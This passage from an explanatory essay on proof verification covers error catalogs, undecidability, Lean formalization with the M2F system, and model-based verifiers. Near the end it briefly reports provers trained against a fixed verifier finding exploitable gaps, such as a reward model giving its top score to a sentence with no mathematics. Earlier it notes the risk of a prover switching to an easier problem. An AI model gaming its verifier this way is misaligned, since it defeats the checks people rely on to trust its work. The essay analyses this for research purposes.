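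The two rules reach every invalid form of propositional logic and no valid one. They are a finite catalog that covers infinitely many errors, which Joseph's remark seemed to rule out. For Aristotle's syllogisms, Jerzy Słupecki had to add another rule before the method reached every invalid form. First-order logic can have no such system, but a verifier can still use complete tests of this kind for steps in a simpler logic.

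Full coverage is also possible in principle if arguments are limited in length. Only finitely many arguments have at most 1,000 characters, so some finite list contains all the wrong ones. But with an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 10<sup>2000</sup> texts of that length to sort. No program can produce the correct list for every length, because it would then be able to decide whether each inference is correct, which no program can do.

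### Listing permitted steps

A more promising reply is to list the steps a prover may take instead of the errors to avoid. In *Fallacies Of Ratiocination*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill calls the rules of the syllogism "a complete protection" against the more obvious deductive fallacies. Modern proof systems extend this protection to all of first-order logic and beyond. Their rules fit on a few pages, and a program can check whether a step follows one of them.

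In effect, this is a catalog with a single error type, "no rule allows this step". It covers every invalid step, including kinds nobody has thought of, because the rules allow only valid steps.

This is consistent with the theorem because the test breaks premise 2. Suppose the rules allow a prover to apply a general statement to one case, and to infer *B* from *A* and "if *A* then *B*". The checker will reject a single step from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal", but the prover can fix this by adding the line "If Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal". Gödel's theorem guarantees that such a fix exists for every valid first-order inference. Being too strict therefore does much less harm here than in a catalog that rejects valid steps with no way to repair them.

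The undecidability of first-order logic still affects how long the repair can be. Suppose a program could calculate, from the length of a valid inference, how long a proof it might need. Checking all proofs up to that length would then settle whether any inference is valid, but Church and Turing showed that no program can settle this in every case. So whatever limit a program calculates from an inference's length, some valid inferences need longer proofs. Ordinary mathematics seldom needs proofs of such extreme length, and the larger practical difficulty has been translating written proofs into a formal language.

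### What a formal checker certifies

The effort needed to formalize mathematics is falling fast. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turned 479 pages of mathematics into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. The sources were 312 pages on real analysis, 140 on convex analysis and 27 from research papers.

M2F first translates definitions and statements and repairs them until the whole project compiles, with placeholders for the proofs. It then leaves the statements unchanged and fills in the proofs. In both stages, it keeps an edit only if Lean's feedback shows an improvement, such as fewer errors or placeholders. It filled in every missing proof for these sources. On FATE-H, a separate test that supplies the formal statements, it proved 96%, compared with 80% for an earlier prover.

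Locking the statements before the second stage stops the prover from switching to an easier problem, but it also preserves any mistake from the first stage. Lean checks that each proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the textbook. M2F therefore links each formal statement to the passage it came from so that people can compare them.

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that *f*(−3) > *f*(2), where *f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*) for all *x* and *f* is strictly increasing for positive *x*. A translator putting the problem into Lean omits "for positive *x*" and makes *f* strictly increasing everywhere. No function satisfies both conditions, because the first gives *f*(−1) = *f*(1) and the second gives *f*(−1) < *f*(1). Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so Lean would accept proofs of both *f*(−3) > *f*(2) and *f*(−3) < *f*(2), and every step in them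 would follow the rules.

A person or model reviewing the translation could easily miss the contradiction, since each condition looks normal by itself. A high success rate at proving the translated statements doesn't show that their premises are consistent, because a statement with contradictory premises is easy to prove once the prover finds the contradiction. It is useful to try to prove 0 = 1 from the premises, or to look for an example that satisfies them all, but neither check works every time. Premises are consistent exactly when the inference from them to a contradiction is invalid, and no program can confirm that in every case.

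Formal checking still greatly reduces the reviewer's work. The M2F project contains 4,116 formal declarations, and a person spending one minute on each could compare them all with the sources in about 69 hours. A reader interested in a single theorem needs to check only its statement and the definitions behind it, not the lemmas in its proof.

### Half-formal checking

Much current research relies on concepts that Lean's libraries don't yet contain. Two systems from 2026 therefore use parts of formal checking but keep the proof in ordinary language.

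*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has a language model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. A model then checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions of any modules it depends on. The dependencies must not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments within the proof. This rule wouldn't catch the L'Hôpital argument discussed earlier, because part of its circular reasoning is in a textbook.

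Explicit premises make it easier to see when a proof relies on a lemma that is too weak. In an attempt at a 2024 olympiad problem, one lemma showed that a set can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later module used the lemma as if it proved that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second, and the system rejected the module.

Explicit conclusions should also help with whole-argument errors, such as the one in the earlier coloring argument, because a module has to include the conclusion that the prover left unwritten.

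The researchers compared the system with a single model that judges the original proof, using GPT-5.4 mini for both and combining up to eight runs. On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false objections. It also found clearly more of the errors in a set of 100 research papers that their authors had later corrected. These gains lack the guarantee that a list of formal rules would give, because a model still judges every module.

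Translation also remains a problem because a model that rewrites a proof may fill in a gap without marking the addition, and the verifier will then approve an argument that the prover never made. The system can reduce this risk by comparing the rewritten proof with the original and correcting any differences, but a model makes that comparison too.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* changes the default verdict instead. Every step starts as "open", and the verifier must write a more detailed derivation before marking it as verified. Each outside result needs a proof or a precise citation. If the verifier can't complete a derivation, the step stays open, even when nobody has found an error in it. The proof passes only when every step is verified, and the system rejects it after five consecutive attempts without progress.

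The verifier can therefore reject a proof with an unfamiliar error simply because it fails to justify the step. On 21 research-level proofs, the system rejected all ten invalid ones. An ordinary check of the whole proof caught eight and missed two that made false mathematics look rigorous. Ten proofs are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a verifier that misses 26% of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about one time in twenty.

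The strict system also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of these relied on a certain kind of group being linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. Specialists take this for granted, so the proof didn't state it, and the verifier didn't accept the proof without it. The objection was reasonable by the standard of a formal proof, which would have to state the assumption, but not by the standard of the proof's intended readers.

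### What the theorem implies for learned verifiers

A trained model with a fixed cutoff between acceptance and rejection is a program that gives a verdict on every input. If its inputs could be of any length, Church and Turing's result would guarantee that it misjudges some first-order inferences. If it also never rejected a valid inference, it would accept some invalid ones. This holds whether or not its training involved a catalog.

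The theorem doesn't establish how common the mistakes are. It is consistent with a verifier that errs on one inference in a trillion or on half of them. It also doesn't establish that the mistakes involve errors outside the verifier's catalog, since a model may also miss catalogued errors, as APRM's verifier did with misapplied lemmas. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real models, because they can read only a limited amount of text.

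The construction of *D* suggests a worry about learned verifiers, because it uses knowledge of a fixed set of tests to find an error that the tests miss. A prover trained against a fixed verifier does something loosely similar by trial and error. But the gaps such provers have found so far, such as a process reward model giving its top score to a sentence with no mathematics, are unrelated to undecidability. The evidence for exploitable gaps in learned verifiers comes from training experiments, and better training might close many of those gaps.

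### Covering only the errors provers make

A verifier's designers can accept the theorem and reply that a catalog only has to cover the errors that provers actually make. Nobody needs protection from an inference about *D* that no prover will ever write. This reply is sensible, but it replaces a mathematical claim with an empirical one, and the evidence for that claim has to meet several conditions:

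- The errors must come from the prover that people will use, after any training against the verifier, and on problems as hard as those they will give it.
- Someone must find the errors without relying on the catalog or the verifier.
- The annotators must be able to answer "fits no type".
- The tester must measure how often the verifier misses natural errors of each named type.

None of the collections discussed so far meets all four conditions. The 100 research papers come close to meeting the second, because their authors disclosed the 109 errors in them. But authors disclose only errors that someone has noticed, and researchers may make different errors from a model trained to satisfy a verifier. The *First Proof* referees judged models' proofs independently of any catalog, but the second batch had only 39 solutions.

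Formal checking could help produce larger samples. If Lean proves the negation of a faithfully translated step, the step is wrong. Researchers could collect such steps from a prover's accepted proofs and count how many fit the catalog. They would still need experts to find true statements with bad justifications, which this method can't detect.
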